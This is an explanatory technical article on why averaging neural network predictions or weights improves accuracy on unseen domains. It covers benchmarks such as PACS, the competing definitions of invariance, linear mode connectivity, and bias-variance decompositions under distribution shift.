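# Why averaging models helps on unseen domains, and whether it preserves invariant representations

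## Unseen domains, ways of averaging models, and what "invariant" means

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning concerned with models that must work on data from domains not seen in training. A *domain* is a source of data, such as one hospital's scanner, one camera in a forest, or one style of drawing. A model that does well on new data from its training domains (in-domain accuracy) often does much worse on data from other domains (out-of-domain accuracy). One remedy that helps fairly consistently is to train several models and average either their predictions or their weights, the numbers inside the networks. Researchers disagree about why this works. Part of the disagreement is over whether averaging preserves "invariant" features, and "invariant" has at least four meanings in the literature.

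### Training on paintings, testing on sketches

The standard small test case is PACS, an image collection that *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced. It is named after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Each domain has the same seven classes, which *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) lists as dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) reports 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

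An experimenter trains a model on three of the domains and tests it on the fourth. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses sketches as its example of the held-out domain. In that case, the model learns from 6,062 photos, paintings and cartoons, and must identify what 3,929 sketches depict. Training includes no sketches, labelled or unlabelled. The sketches lack much of the colour and surface texture that helps identify an elephant in the other domains.

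The baseline for such tests is ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average loss, ignoring which domain each example came from. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) recounts that the benchmark suite DomainBed, which includes PACS, showed that a careful implementation of ERM can match or exceed many methods designed for new domains. Most of the averages discussed below combine ERM-trained models, so any gain over a single ERM model comes from the averaging.

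### Invariant and spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the weakness of ERM with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same in every domain. The background is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. Suppose 80% of the cows in one training domain stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both domains, but the difference in its strength is evidence that it is unreliable, and pooling the domains removes that evidence.

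Their numerical example shows how strong the pull of a spurious feature can be. A cause $X_1$ produces the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn produces a side effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, and leaves $X_1$ with less than a tenth. Least squares gives more weight to $X_2$ because it tracks $Y$ more closely in training. If an outside influence fixes $X_2$ at a million in a new domain, the prediction is far off, while the rule based on $X_1$ works as before. With ample data, every ERM run on this problem ends at the same coefficients,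 so averaging the runs would change nothing here, even if a paper reports that averaging helps on new domains in general.

### Two kinds of shift

A sketch and a cow on a beach defeat a model in different ways. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put the difference into formulas. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ range over features that do not determine the label. Some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two distributions; call that set $\mathcal S$. The rest occur in both; call that set $\mathcal T$. Then

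$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz .$$

The first quantity, *diversity shift*, measures how much the test data contain features absent from training, as when pencil sketches replace photographs. The second, *correlation shift*, measures how much the relationship between familiar features and labels changes. The usual example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour is strongly correlated with the label in training, and the correlation reverses at test time, although the colours and digits stay the same. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

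Ye and colleagues estimated the two kinds of shift in existing datasets and found that most had mainly one kind. PACS, for example, has mainly diversity shift. ImageNet-V2, a re-collection of the ImageNet photo benchmark, looks virtually identical to the original but still showed a non-trivial amount of correlation shift.

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses looser definitions that suffice for most purposes. It defines diversity shift (also known as covariate shift) as any change in the distribution of inputs, $p(X)$, and correlation shift (also known as concept shift) as any change in how labels depend on inputs, $p(Y\mid X)$.

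### Ways of combining models

Take $M$ trained networks of the same architecture, the *members*, with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. A *prediction ensemble* runs all of them on an input and averages the outputs. A *weight average* first averages the weights and then runs the single network that results:

$$f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m}f(x,\theta_m),\qquad f_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)=f\Big(x,\;\frac1M\sum_m\theta_m\Big).$$

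If a network's outputs depended linearly on its weights, averaging weights and averaging predictions would give identical results. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, but they are nearly linear over short distances. When each member's output is expanded around the mean weights, the first-order terms are proportional to the members' deviations from the mean, so they cancel in the average because those deviations sum to zero. This leaves a difference of order $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance of any member from the mean. For members that lie close together, a weight average therefore approximates a prediction ensemble with less compute.

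Weight averaging is appealing largely because it needs only one forward pass per input. An ensemble of twenty networks needs twenty, which *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) calls impractical for real deployment. Averaging twenty networks still requires training each one separately, unless they all come from one run.

Averaging snapshots from a single training run takes the least compute. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) describes two well-known methods. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses a special learning-rate schedule and collects the weights at intervals. SWAD collects them more often and, to avoid overfitting, only from a limited part of training. Snapshots from one run share their starting point, settings and data order, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

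Averaging across runs gives more variety. The developer takes a *pre-trained* network, one that has already learned from a large general dataset, and *fine-tunes* it (trains it further on the task at hand) many times. In Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), the method of Ramé and colleagues, the runs differ in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, data order and image augmentations, and the final average includes up to 60 of them. "Model soups" similarly averages fine-tuned models. Both methods have a selective variant that ranks the runs by validation accuracy and adds each one only if the average does not get worse. However, too much variety from extreme settings could make the DiWA average perform worse than the individual models in it.

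The last form, WiSE-FT, has only two members. It interpolates between a pre-trained network and its fine-tuned descendant, $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where the first is CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and the second is CLIP after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Because these are not two runs of the same training procedure, an explanation that treats members as interchangeable runs does not automatically apply to them.

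### When weights can be averaged at all

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a useless network. One reason is that the units in a layer have no fixed order. In one network, unit 1 may respond to fur and unit 2 to wheels, while another network computes the same function with the roles swapped. Averaging them position by position gives two units that each respond to a mixture of fur and wheels. Differences in scale cause a similar problem. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. The settings (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both multiply the input by 1, but their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), multiplies it by 25.5. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this kind of rescaling to prove that the error at points between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily large.

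The property that makes averaging possible is *linear mode connectivity*: accuracy does not fall along the straight line between two sets of weights. The usual measure is the *loss barrier*, the largest amount by which the loss on that line exceeds a straight interpolation of the two end losses $\mathcal L(\theta_a)$ and $\mathcal L(\theta_b)$:

$$B(\theta_a,\theta_b)=\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]}\Big(\mathcal L(\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b)-\big[\lambda\mathcal L(\theta_a)+(1-\lambda)\mathcal L(\theta_b)\big]\Big).$$

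Starting two copies from the same random weights is not enough to remove the barrier. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained pairs of copies from the same initial weights, varying only the data order and random augmentation. For every network except the smallest, error on the line between the copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier vanished when they trained a network before copying it, for 3% of training with a small network on the CIFAR-10 images and 20% with the much larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

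Pre-training has the same effect. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between networks trained from random weights. The fine-tuned networks also had far more similar features. In an early layer of a chest X-ray network, feature similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.009 for the pair trained from scratch. So the shared starting point that allows weight averaging also limits how different the averaged models can be.

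There are exceptions on both sides. Re-ordering the units of one network to match another can remove the loss barrier between two independently trained networks; *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) cites a success on CIFAR-10. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without re-ordering. At 32 times the normal width, the midpoint of two independently trained ResNet-20 networks lost only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, and its outputs closely matched those of the prediction ensemble. They worked mainly with simple image datasets, and the loss barrier disappeared only after they recalibrated the network's confidence. Conversely, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained start can settle in separate low-loss regions, and that models in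 different regions generalise differently to new domains, so a shared start makes averaging likely to work but does not guarantee it.

### Four meanings of "invariant"

In its oldest sense, a function $f$ is invariant to a transformation $T$ of its input if $f(T(x))=f(x)$. For example, a classifier is invariant to reflection if it gives the same answer for a picture and its mirror image. This definition does not involve domains. Whether invariance is desirable depends on the task. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colour changes, which are harmless for many objects but not for traffic lights.

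Write $\Phi(x)$ for a network's internal encoding, or *representation*, of an input. In a second sense, the representation is domain-invariant if $\Phi(X)$ has the same distribution in every domain, so that nobody could tell from the features alone which domain an image came from. "Alignment" methods train for this directly, but it can be the wrong goal. If one domain is mostly cows and another mostly camels, any feature that reveals the animal will be distributed differently in the two, and forcing the distributions to match damages the classifier. In the numerical example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the distribution of the true cause $X_1$ changes between domains, so alignment would reject the only feature worth keeping.

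They propose a third sense, in which the *best classifier* on top of the features is the same in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that solve

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in domain $e$. For the common loss functions the constraint means that the expected label, given the features, does not depend on the domain. Shape passes this test. Background fails, because the odds that a green picture shows a cow differ between the two domains. A representation that discards everything also passes, which is why the objective asks for low loss as well. The constraint is awkward to optimise, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty that grows when a small rescaling of the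 classifier would lower the loss in some domain.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same goal by averaging classifiers. Each domain controls one classifier, the prediction is the mean of them all, and each classifier adjusts until none can lower its own domain's loss. The average is invariant because the classifiers were trained together under this rule, and averaging models from independent runs does not guarantee invariance.

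The fourth sense comes from work on averaging itself. A *run-invariant* feature is one that every training run learns, whatever its seed and data order. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) use this sense in *WARM* when they write that weight averaging keeps the "invariant predictive mechanisms" across runs. The definition again does not involve domains, and it is easy to confuse this sense with the third. If every run on the cow photographs learns to detect grass, then grass is run-invariant but spurious. Conversely, a reliable cue that only one run in five learns is invariant across domains but not run-invariant. Evidence that averaging preserves run-invariant features is therefore relevant to new domains only to the extent that the features all runs learn are also the reliable ones.

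Vuong and colleagues add a distinction that applies to both the second and third senses. A strictly invariant representation contains the stable information and nothing that varies with the domain, while an *invariance-preserving* one contains all the stable information and possibly much else. They prove that without this weaker property, no classifier on top of the features can be optimal in every domain. A network that encodes both the cow's shape and the grass preserves the invariant information, but a classifier trained on top of it may still rely on the grass.

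### The rival accounts

The simplest explanation for why averaging helps is that it reduces variance. Far from the training data, each run's predictions depend partly on chance, and averaging cancels out these random differences. Ramé and colleagues argued for this explanation in 2022 by decomposing the error on a new domain. If they are right, gains should grow with the number of models averaged and with how much those models disagree, and they should appear under diversity shift. Averaging should not correct mistakes that all runs share, so it should fail on Colored MNIST. Prediction ensembles should do about as well as weight averages.

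The explanation in *WARM*, that averaging preserves run-invariant features, applies only to weight averages. Averaging weights keeps the features that all runs learned and weakens those peculiar to one run. Google DeepMind slides on the work locate this effect in the second-order term, which the approximation above neglects. The explanation's distinctive prediction is that when some training labels are wrong, a weight average should retain less memorisation of them than a prediction ensemble of the same members, because each run memorises them in its own way.

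Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit of averaging to diverse spurious features rather than to invariant ones. In their account, called *spurious feature diversification*, the models rely on different unreliable cues, and their average relies on each cue only a little, so no single cue decides the answer. For example, suppose two models classify a photo of a brown-furred dog on grass. One relies partly on the background and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other relies partly on fur and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, is right. If this account is correct, averaging should sometimes help even under correlation shift, provided the models rely on different cues.

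A statistician could fairly call the disagreement between those two models variance. Random scatter can also produce cases where the average is right and every member is wrong, so such cases alone don't show which explanation is correct. A sharper test is to examine which features the average encodes. It should use more spurious features than any one member, with less weight on each, if Lin and colleagues are right, but fewer if weight averaging removes whatever is specific to a single run.

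The SWAD paper attributes the gain to flat minima. Averaged weights tend to lie in a broad, flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm, and the paper argues that such solutions generalise better to new domains. If so, other methods that find equally flat regions should bring the same gain, and a prediction ensemble, which has no single position among the weights, should gain nothing from flatness. Ramé and colleagues raised three objections in 2022. The theoretical bound behind the account does not control the effect of the distribution shift itself. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat regions directly, does worse than weight averaging on new domains. Combining the two methods helps on in-domain data but not on unseen domains, which is hard to explain if flatness is what matters there.

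## Theory: how averaging changes bias and variance on a new domain

The variance explanation relies on a statistical identity that holds for test data from any domain. The identity splits the expected error of an average into a part that all runs share and a part that differs between them, and averaging shrinks only the part that differs. It is harder to show how much each part contributes to the error on a new domain.

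### The decomposition for squared error

Let $f$ be the predictor that one run produces. A run's random ingredients include its sample of training data, seed, data order and settings. For a test input $x$ with label $y$, let $\bar f(x)$ be the mean prediction over all possible runs. An average of $M$ members has the same mean as each member, so its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x))^2\big]=\big(y-\bar f(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)\big).$$

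The variance of a mean of $M$ quantities is the sum of their $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ pairwise covariances, divided by $M^2$. If all members have the same distribution, and so do all pairs, this gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x))^2\big]=\mathrm{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov}.$$

The bias, $y-\bar f(x)$, is the error of the mean prediction. The variance is the expected squared distance of one run's prediction from that mean. The covariance measures how much two runs' predictions deviate from the mean in the same direction.

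Suppose the squared bias is 0.04, the variance 0.09 and the covariance 0.03. A single model then has an expected error of 0.13. Averaging two models lowers it to 0.10, four to 0.085 and twenty to 0.073, and the limit is 0.07 as the number of models grows. Adding the second model gives half of the possible reduction. Averaging $M$ models reduces the expected error by $\frac{M-1}{M}(\mathrm{var}-\mathrm{cov})$, which does not depend on the bias.

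Covariance arises because the averaged models usually learn from the same training set and often start from the same pre-trained weights. If the runs are otherwise independent, the covariance is the part of the variance that comes from the shared data and starting weights, and more runs with the same data and start cannot remove it. The rest of the variance is the spread between runs with the same data and starting weights.

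Whether a shared mistake counts as bias or covariance depends partly on which quantities are treated as random. If we treat the training set and the starting point as fixed, the covariance in the example is zero and the average squared bias is 0.07. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) warn in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* that leaving a source of randomness out of the mean moves part of the variance into the bias. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of bias for the same model on a new domain, even when they agree on all its predictions.

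At any test point, the squared error of an averaged prediction equals the mean of the members' squared errors minus the variance of their predictions. A prediction ensemble's squared error is therefore never higher than its members' average, even under correlation shift, though it can be higher than its best member's. Because this is guaranteed for any set of members, a squared error below the members' average on a new domain is not by itself evidence that the ensemble uses better features.

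### From predictions to weights

Ramé and colleagues, in their 2022 work on Diverse Weight Averaging, carry the decomposition over to weight averages by adding a fourth term:

$$\mathbb E\big[\text{error of } f_{\mathrm{WA}}\big]=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

Here $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance between the mean weights and the member farthest from them. They call this the *locality* term. It comes from the Taylor expansion in which the first-order differences between a weight average and a prediction ensemble cancel. With $\Delta_m=\theta_m-\bar\theta$ for the deviation of member $m$ from the mean weights, the leading difference that remains is

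$$f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)-f_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)\approx\frac{1}{2M}\sum_m \Delta_m^{\top}\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)\,\Delta_m .$$

The matrix in the middle is the curvature of the network's output with respect to its weights, not the curvature of the loss. For example, in a two-weight network that multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$, the members $(1.1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1.1)$ both multiply by 0.99, and their weight average $(1,1)$ multiplies by 1, a difference of 0.01. Members nine times as far from the same average, at $(1.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1.9)$, both multiply by 0.19, so the difference is 0.81, which is 81 times as large.

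Covariance and locality trade off against each other. Members with very different predictions have low covariance, but their weights tend to lie far apart. When Ramé and colleagues drew the training settings of twenty networks from extreme ranges, the weight average classified 56.6% of images correctly on a held-out domain of artworks, while the prediction ensemble of the same kind of networks classified 64.3% correctly.

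The $O(\bar\Delta^2)$ notation gives the rate at which the difference between the weight average and the ensemble vanishes as the members come together, but not the sign of that difference or its size at the distances that occur in practice. In practice, Ramé and colleagues require only linear mode connectivity instead of strict closeness, which makes the average usable but doesn't guarantee that its outputs match the ensemble's. With milder settings, their weight averages did slightly better than the ensembles, and they left the reason to future work. The decomposition can't explain this result, since bias, variance and covariance are the same for both. If weight averaging has a special ability to filter features, as *WARM* proposes, the effect would have to be in the neglected $O(\bar\Delta^2)$ term.

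For snapshots from a single run, there is direct evidence that the neglected second-order term is small. *Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps a running mean of the weights from near the start of fine-tuning to the end. It compares the second-order term with the averaged network's outputs on data from an unseen domain. The term clustered around zero, while the outputs spread much more widely.

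Snapshots violate the formula's assumption that all members have the same distribution, because late snapshots have trained longer than early ones. Ramé and colleagues fix this by numbering the snapshots in random order, which does not change the average. The fix is valid, but the "variance" then includes the systematic difference between early and late snapshots as well as random variation.

### Cross-entropy

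Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. Arpit and colleagues use a decomposition for this loss:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,f(x))\big]=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\bar f(x)\big)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f(x)\,\|\,f(x))\big].$$

The left side is the expected loss of one model. The first term on the right is the loss of the averaged prediction and corresponds to the squared bias. The second term replaces the variance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This term is never negative, and it is zero only if all runs predict the same probabilities. Arpit and colleagues conclude that an ensemble has a strictly lower expected loss on the new domain than a single model.

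They define $\bar f$ as the plain mean of the predicted probabilities, but the equation is false for that mean. It holds if $\bar f$ is the normalised geometric mean, which results from averaging the *logits*, the scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. For example, if two models give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their mean loss is 0.399. Averaging the logits gives a probability of 0.75, with a loss of 0.288 and a KL term of 0.112, which add up to the mean loss apart from rounding. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.7, and the two terms then add up to 0.475. The error matters little because their own ensembles average logits. Averaging probabilities also gives a loss no higher than the members' mean loss, but the size of the reduction then depends on which class is correct.

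A real ensemble gets only part of this gain. In the formula, $\bar f$ averages over infinitely many models, each trained on a fresh sample of data. A real ensemble has only a few members, trained on one dataset or on different splits of it, so some of the KL term remains. Arpit and colleagues use this to explain why an ensemble of weight-averaged networks beats an ensemble of ordinary ones. Each weight-averaged network already approximates an ensemble of many snapshots, so a small ensemble of them comes closer to $\bar f$.

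### Bias on a new domain

Ramé and colleagues make two claims about how these terms change when the domain does. The first concerns bias. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the functions that give the correct label in the training and test domains, and let $\mathcal X_S$ and $\mathcal X_T$ be the sets of inputs that can occur in each. Assume that labels contain no noise and that the in-domain bias is small, meaning that $\bar f$ is within $\epsilon$ of the correct answer at every input in $\mathcal X_S$. Then, if the difference between the two labelling functions is bounded, the expected squared bias on the test domain is

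$$\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\cap\mathcal X_S}\!\!\big(f_T(x)-f_S(x)\big)^2p_T(x)\,dx}_{\text{correlation shift}}\;+\;\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\setminus\mathcal X_S}\!\!\big(f_T(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2p_T(x)\,dx}_{\text{support mismatch}}\;+\;O(\epsilon).$$

The proof splits the test inputs into those that could have occurred in training and those that could not. On inputs that could have occurred, a model that has learned the training domain well reproduces $f_S$, so its error is the difference between the training domain's labels and the new domain's labels. On the other inputs, training does not constrain the mean prediction.

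The correlation term counts only inputs that can occur in both domains with different correct labels. A picture of a cow on a beach adds nothing to it, because the correct label is "cow" in both domains. If training could not have included such a picture, the resulting error counts as support mismatch. For the sketches in PACS, the correlation term is practically zero, since hardly any pencil sketch could pass for a photograph, painting or cartoon. Diversity shift consists of inputs absent from training, so by the paper's own formula it can raise bias through support mismatch, as well as raising variance. The paper's summary, that correlation shift raises bias and diversity shift raises variance, is therefore too simple.

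Ramé and colleagues describe the mismatch term as irreducible when the inputs are raw images, because any labelling is possible outside the training support. They therefore apply the analysis to features instead. A good pre-trained encoder may place a sketched elephant near a photographed one, so that the two domains overlap. The correlation term then compares the expected label given the features in the two domains. If the representation is invariant in the sense of Arjovsky and colleagues, this term is zero over the features that occur in both domains. Pre-training or the training objective has to provide that invariance, and nothing in the derivation suggests that averaging creates it.

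The small-bias assumption is plausible for a large network trained long enough on a large, representative dataset. Ramé and colleagues note that it may fail for a running mean that starts after 100 batches, because the early snapshots have not yet fitted the data. Without the assumption, two more terms appear. The first is the in-domain bias, weighted by how often each input occurs in the new domain. The second is an interaction between the in-domain bias and the change in labels. It is negative if the two have opposite signs, which means the mean prediction already leans towards the new labels.

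The weighted term can be large even if the labelling rule never changes. Tripuraneni and colleagues computed bias and variance exactly, in the limit of large dimension, for *random-feature regression*, which uses a network with one hidden layer and trains only the output layer, leaving the hidden weights random. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the training and test domains differ only in the inputs' covariance. They found that such a shift can raise or lower the bias. For example, suppose the true coefficient on some direction is 1, but the mean predictor has learned 0.5 because the training inputs hardly vary along that direction. The squared bias from that direction is a quarter of the inputs' variance along it, so it is 0.0025 in training if the variance there is 0.01, and 0.25 in the new domain if the variance there is 1.

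Averaging does not reduce this bias, however many models are included. If every run puts a weight of about 0.9 on green background, the average of a thousand runs will also be about 0.9, with very little variance, so the averaged model still relies on the background. Averaging should therefore fail on Colored MNIST.

Reliable cues that every run learns survive averaging in the same way. If cues contribute additively to the prediction, a cue that a fifth of the runs learn keeps a fifth of its weight in the average, whether or not it holds in other domains. As more runs are averaged, the result converges to the mean predictor, which is not necessarily the invariant predictor.

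### Variance on a new domain

The second claim, that variance grows with diversity shift, needs stronger assumptions. Ramé and colleagues fix the training set and the network's initial weights, and let everything else about a run vary. This leaves the difference between variance and covariance, which is the part averaging can remove.

They then assume the *kernel regime*. A very wide network can fit its data while its weights barely move, so its output is nearly linear in them. Its behaviour then depends on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the *neural tangent kernel* $K(x,x')$. Two images are similar under $K$ if a change of weights that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. Ramé and colleagues treat the trained network as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gives a closed formula for the variance at $x$:

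$$\mathrm{var}(x)=K(x,x)-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x),$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs. The first term is the variance before training, and the second is what the training data remove.

The third assumption is that every training input has the same self-similarity $\lambda_S$ and almost no similarity to the others. This makes the inverse easy to compute, and the formula reduces to $K(x,x)-\frac{1}{\lambda_S}\sum_i K(x,x_i)^2$. If all self-similarities are 1, a test image with a similarity of 0.5 to two training images and none to the rest has a variance of $1-0.25-0.25=0.5$. A sketch with a similarity of 0.1 to ten training images has a variance of 0.9.

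Averaging over the test inputs gives the result they wanted:

$$\mathbb E_{x_T}\big[\mathrm{var}(x_T)\big]=\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(X_S,X_T)+\lambda_T-\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\beta_T+O(\epsilon).$$

Here $n_S$ is the number of training inputs, and $\epsilon$ now bounds the similarity between different training inputs. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a distance between two samples. Its square is the sum of the average similarities within each sample, minus twice the average similarity between them, with similarity measured here by $K^2$. The quantities $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$ describe how similar the test inputs are to themselves and to one another, so they don't depend on the training set. For a given test set, the variance therefore increases with the distance between the training and test inputs.

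Real networks only partly meet these assumptions. In the kernel regime, features do not change during training, but fine-tuning a deep network usually changes them, so the result cannot show what averaging does to learned representations. The theory also assumes that training inputs are dissimilar. If no two training photographs are similar under $K$, a new photograph from the same domain will hardly resemble any of them either. The formula then gives it nearly the maximum variance, as it does for a sketch, so variance would no longer distinguish familiar domains from unfamiliar ones. Ramé and colleagues point to evidence that a trained network's kernel has blocks of similar inputs, which would restore the distinction, but they only outline a proof of an upper bound for that case.

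The step from networks to Gaussian processes is even more doubtful. The paper uses the process's variance after seeing the data to describe the spread between runs from one fixed start. But that spread is zero for a model that is linear in its weights and has enough of them to fit the data exactly, if gradient descent without weight decay drives its squared error to zero. Every such run ends at the exact fit nearest to the start, whatever the order of the data. Varying the weight decay, dropout or augmentation would produce some spread, but there is no reason to expect it to match the formula. Different random starts produce a spread that vanishes on the training inputs and grows away from them. The argument therefore suits prediction ensembles from separate starts better than weight averages, which usually need a shared start.

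The broad idea does not depend on this proof. Training data constrain predictions more tightly on similar inputs than on distant ones, so runs that agree in-domain can disagree elsewhere. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the error on a new domain comes from this disagreement.

### Lower loss, lower accuracy

The decompositions concern expected loss, but most experiments report accuracy, and averaging can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose three models classify an image into one of two classes and assign the correct class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of the three are right, but their mean probability is 0.373, so the average is wrong and accuracy on this image falls from two thirds to zero. The loss still improves. Squared error falls from a mean of 0.430 across the three models to 0.393 for the average, and cross-entropy falls from 1.22 to 1.11 when the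 logits are averaged instead.

Accuracy behaves differently because it depends only on which side of the decision boundary a prediction falls. Averaging removes scatter, which moves each prediction towards the typical one. If three independent runs are each right about an image with probability 0.6, their majority vote is right with probability 0.648, but if each is right with probability 0.4, the vote is right with probability 0.352. Roughly speaking, averaging raises accuracy over a whole domain if the images that runs usually get right outnumber those they usually get wrong. This is normally true in-domain, but it may not be under a severe shift, and then a larger ensemble can have both lower loss and lower accuracy.

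### Later theory on covariate shift

More recent work derives the effect of averaging in simpler models, without the Gaussian-process step. Two studies from 2026 assume pure covariate shift, the setting where the variance account should work best.

*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) analyses models related to random forests. Each member of the ensemble randomly divides the input space into cells. To predict at $x$, the ensemble takes the cell containing $x$ from every member and averages the labels of the training points in those cells. If training data are scarce near $x$, a single cell may contain almost no points, which makes the prediction very noisy. The union of several cells is larger and contains more points.

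In the paper's main example, the test inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the training inputs have density $(\alpha+1)x^\alpha$, which falls towards zero as $x$ does. With $\alpha=2$, a tenth of the test inputs lie below 0.1, but only a thousandth of the training inputs do. For an ensemble of $M$ members, the quantity that controls the variance in the error bound is infinite when $M\le\alpha$. When $M\ge\alpha+2$, the estimator learns at the best rate that any method can guarantee. At $\alpha=2$, the bound is therefore infinite for two members, and four are enough to reach the best rate. A larger $\alpha$, meaning a more severe shift, raises both thresholds. But an infinite bound does not prove that small ensembles fail.

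The example supports the claim that averaging matters more as the shift grows, though the mechanism differs from the one in neural networks. Combining members helps here by bringing in more neighbours, and the members' random cuts do not depend on the data, so there are no learned features to keep or discard. The test inputs must lie within the training support, which excludes cases like training on photographs and testing on sketches. Since this ensemble pools labels instead of taking a plain mean of its members' predictions, its bias can differ from theirs. The bias part of the error bound grows slowly with the number of members, because adding members brings in neighbours farther from $x$.

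In linear models, averaging may work less well than training one model on all the data. *Ridge regression* is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients. Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, compare one ridge model trained on data from all sources with an average of models trained on one source each. The sources differ in their mean inputs but share the true coefficients. They treat those coefficients as random, tune each model's penalty, and argue that the pooled model then always has lower error. In their simulations with two sources, the averaged model's error was between 1.06 and 1.62 times the pooled model's.

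Without a penalty, whether the average or the pooled model has lower error depends on the number of features $p$ and the total number of samples $n$. For two equal sources with $p/n=\gamma<\frac12$, the average has $(1-\gamma)/(1-2\gamma)$ times the error of the pooled model, which is 1.5 times at $\gamma=\frac14$. The average has its clearest advantage when $p$ is close to $n$, because the pooled model then has just enough parameters to fit every training label, including the noise, and its variance becomes very large. With twice as many features as samples, the pooled model has lower error only if the noise variance is below about 0.19 times the signal variance.

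Ramchandran and Mukherjee also split the data at random instead of by source, and the results did not change. Averaging helped through regularisation, not by providing a specialist for each source. Their ensemble members see different data, unlike networks that differ only in seed, so the comparison does not carry over directly to the ensembles in domain generalisation. It still suggests that studies of those ensembles could test whether a better-regularised single model would perform as well.

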